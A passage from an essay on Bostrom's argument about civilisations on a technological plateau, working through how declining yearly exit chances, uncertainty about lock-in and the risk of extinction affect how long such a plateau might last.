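Bostrom himself notes that the argument fails if the yearly chance of leaving falls towards zero fast enough. A civilisation has some chance of staying forever if the yearly chances, added together over an endless future, come to a finite total and none of them is 100%. Suppose the chance starts at 0.01% a year and halves after every thousand years. The yearly chances then add up to 0.2, and about 82% of civilisations never leave. If the chance shrinks too slowly for the total to be finite, all of them eventually leave, though this can take a very long time.

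| Years on the plateau | Chance of leaving stays at 0.01% a year | Chance halves every 1,000 years | Chance is 0.01% ÷ (1 + years/1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% remain | 82% remain | 79% remain |
| 100,000 | 0.0045% | 82% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | practically none | 82% | 50% |

It is hard to see why the chance would shrink like this for most of the causes Bostrom considers. A taboo against new technology could weaken in any generation, and each success in a long research programme makes the next attempt easier or at least better informed. Lock-in is different because a regime that learned from every failed rebellion could become harder to overthrow.

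Uncertainty about lock-in also limits how unlikely a lasting plateau can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a civilisation on a plateau is completely locked in, and a 90% chance that it has a 0.01% chance of leaving each year. The chance that it is still there after 100,000 years is about 10%, almost entirely because it may be locked in. A longer period hardly lowers that figure, so showing that a plateau is very unlikely to last indefinitely requires showing that permanent lock-in is very unlikely.

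The calculation also doesn't distinguish between leaving the plateau by becoming posthuman and leaving it by going extinct. If a civilisation had a 0.01% chance of passing a posthuman threshold each year and a 0.02% chance of extinction, it would almost certainly leave the plateau within 100,000 years, but two times out of three it would do so by going extinct.
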